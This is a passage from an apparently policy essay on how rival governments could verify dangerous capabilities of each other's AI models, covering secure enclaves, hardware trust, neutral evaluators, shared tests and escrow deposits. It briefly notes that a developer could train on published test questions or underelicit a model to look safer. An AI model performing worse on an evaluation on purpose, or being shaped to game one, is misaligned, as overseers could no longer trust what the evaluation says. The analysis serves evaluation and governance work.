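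An enclave also cannot force a developer to submit its real model. Attestation shows that the software stayed the same during the test, but the developer could have loaded a weaker model than the one it sells. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes proposed hardware that could prove a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details. A developer that publishes its weights could offer a simpler proof today by giving the evaluator a fingerprint of the weights before the test. After the release, anyone could check whether the published files match. Moonshot or DeepSeek could do this, but OpenAI would have to show someone the model it sells.

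Publication still depends on the developer's consent. The two sides could write code that sends the score straight to the public, but the developer would have to approve that code before it ran.

### When the other side made the chip

An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip's maker don't conspire. In the Gemini test, the companies were Google, Intel and NVIDIA. All three are American, so a Chinese government evaluator with a valuable set of hacking questions would fear that the US government might secretly order them to help it read the questions. A Chinese developer would have the same fear about its weights. CAISI would likewise have little reason to trust an enclave on Huawei's chips.

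American developers would worry more about physical access to the machine. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA didn't design the H100's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so an American developer wouldn't want its weights on one in Beijing. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of enclaves that process private WhatsApp messages. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

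Inspecting a chip wouldn't be enough for a government to trust the hardware. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the only known ways to map them all destroy the chip. Harack and colleagues add that there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so a government could take one apart, find nothing wrong and still not trust the next. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that today's enclaves can already support some verification but probably can't keep secrets from every state.

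The two sides might not need to trust the AI chip if they controlled everything around it, because a back door is little use to a spy when no signal can leave the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes simple, open-source monitoring devices that both sides would vet and perhaps build together. It also describes "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides guard, possibly inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build some of these monitoring devices within months, because older, simpler chips would be good enough.

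A whole data centre that both governments trust would take longer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it would require either confidence in every supplier of the AI chips or enough layers of ordinary security to make up for untrusted chips. That might take years of joint work. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on verification built into hardware. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

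### An evaluator in a third country

Singapore's institute is an obvious candidate for a neutral evaluator. It has tested a Google model in an enclave, and Singapore wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Such an evaluator could restore two of the missing supports. It could agree to arbitration and waive any immunity, so a developer would have someone to sue. It would also want to keep testing both American and Chinese models, so it would have a reason to protect everyone's secrets.

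The developer, both rival governments and the host country would all have to agree. The White House could object, as it did when it asked American developers to hold models back from Britain. Beijing might not regard Singapore as neutral, because Singapore belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that the United States and its partners launched without China.

A small institute that held both countries' secrets would also be an attractive target for both countries' spies. An enclave would reduce this danger by keeping the weights from the institute, but the institute would still know the results. If it found that a Chinese model could break into American power stations, it would have to decide whom to tell. The developer and both governments would need to settle that before the test, and agreeing on it would probably be harder than agreeing on an evaluator.

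### Joint teams on neutral ground

The two governments could instead send their own people to a data centre in a third country. In the version Harack and colleagues describe, both sides check the hardware and guard the building, and normally nothing goes in or out unless both agree. Each might also keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack on the site.

Harack and colleagues would leave as much of the checking as possible to software, because a computer's memory, unlike a person's, can be wiped. When software gives an unclear answer, human assessors could look at the sensitive material and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest signalling the answer with flags that both sides could see from far outside the building. Assessors might afterwards have to stay away from government and AI companies for some years. In an extreme case they might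 have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

This arrangement replaces the NDA with guards and restrictions on the assessors, and prepublication review with a limit on what anyone can send out. The developer, both governments and the host would have to consent, and the assessors would have to accept an unusual job. The American side might also need an exemption from its own rules, because the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in November.

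The arrangement could fail if an assessor leaked information after returning home, or if the host country seized the building. It could also fail over a disputed answer. If a Chinese assessor signalled that an American model was dangerous, the developer would want to know why, and the explanation might reveal the secret questions.

### One published test for both sides

Washington and Beijing could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a test that each side runs on its own models. No model would cross a border, so neither side would need an NDA or a court. Each government would need only its own developers' cooperation. This would go only slightly further than the exchange of evaluation practices that Bessent has said he expects.

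Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar proposal in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that China and the United States shouldn't wait for trust before they cooperate. Third parties would run replicable tests for dangers such as attack code and deception before a model's release. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would work out what to test and how to check the results without exposing weights or trade secrets.

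Dong is fair about why each side doubts the other. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as tied to those companies' interests, and Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong doesn't say who would run the tests or how cheating would be punished, but does call for outside verification, which American critics could hardly object to in principle.

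If each side tests its own models, neither has much reason to believe the other's results. A developer could train its model on the published questions to look safer, or make little effort to find out what the model can do. Suppose the two governments publish 500 hacking tasks and a Chinese developer reports that its new model solves 12% of them. A month later the developer publishes the weights, and CAISI runs the same tasks and finds that the model solves 35%. The developer may have lied, or CAISI's engineers may have been better at getting the model to perform.

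*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Singapore, recommends always grading answers by the same criteria. But a prompt that works well on one model can work badly on another, so using identical prompts may underestimate what a model can do. The guide also recommends keeping some questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models train on them. That would improve a shared test, but someone would have to keep the private part secret.

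CAISI could at least catch a large discrepancy once the weights were public, and the developer would know this when it reported its score. China couldn't check closed American models this way, so the Americans would have to let a third party or an enclave confirm their results, or ask Beijing to accept them unverified.

### A deposit that a cheat would lose

Courts deter leaks because they can take the leaker's money. Two governments could create a similar threat by depositing money with an escrow agent, a third party that would pay it out if an arbiter found that one of them had broken its promise.

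Hostile governments have used deposits before. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, cites two cases, with sums in 2024 dollars. In 1981 Iran deposited $3.95 billion as part of the agreement that ended the hostage crisis with the United States, and in 2003 Libya put $4.6 billion in a Swiss bank to get sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing lifted. A tribunal in The Hague paid American claimants from Iran's deposit. Iran was supposed to top it up, but in the 1990s it let the balance fall below the agreed minimum. Both countries had also accepted these terms under heavy pressure, and it is hard to see who could put such pressure on the United States or China.

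The size of the deposit would depend mostly on how likely the victim was to catch and prove a leak. In the earlier example of two governments testing each other's models, the thief gained $500 million and had a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing future tests worth $400 million, an expected loss of $80 million. To deter the theft, the deposit has to add the other $420 million to the thief's expected loss. If the arbiter finds the evidence convincing in half of the cases where the victim detects a leak, the thief loses its deposit one time in ten, so the deposit has to be $4.2 billion.

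| Chance that the victim detects the leak | Chance that the arbiter is then convinced | What the evaluator could steal | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | $500 million | $4.2 billion |
| 1 in 5 | Certain | $500 million | $2.1 billion |
| 4 in 5 | 1 in 2 | $500 million | $450 million |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | $50 million, because an enclave hides the rest | None |

Either government could afford a $4.2 billion deposit, but an honest government could lose it if the arbiter wrongly blamed it for a leak. If the chance of that were 2% a year, the government's expected loss would be $84 million a year, to protect tests worth $40 million a year. The developer might also exaggerate a leak if it stood to receive the deposit. Paying the money to someone else would remove that incentive, but would leave the developer with no compensation for a stolen secret.

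Some scholars suggest avoiding a human arbiter by putting the deposits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. Lehmann is sceptical because someone the parties trust still has to tell the program that a breach happened. The program also can't collect money that the governments haven't already paid in.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a deposit to back a much bigger promise, that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They point out that a government could behave well until it got its money back and then cheat. If powerful AI had made the country much richer, a sum that looks large today might also seem trivial to it, and it might be able to take the deposit back by force. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

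Their most practical idea is to use AI chips as the deposit. A government would keep a large number of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The chips could stay there indefinitely because their owner would still get some use from them. This would suit the United States better than China, which has trouble buying the best chips and would be reluctant to send any abroad.

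Both governments would have to agree on the sum, the arbiter and the escrow agent, and Congress would probably have to approve the American share. China would be especially careful about the escrow agent. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and China would want to be sure that a deposit for AI testing couldn't be frozen in a dispute over Taiwan.
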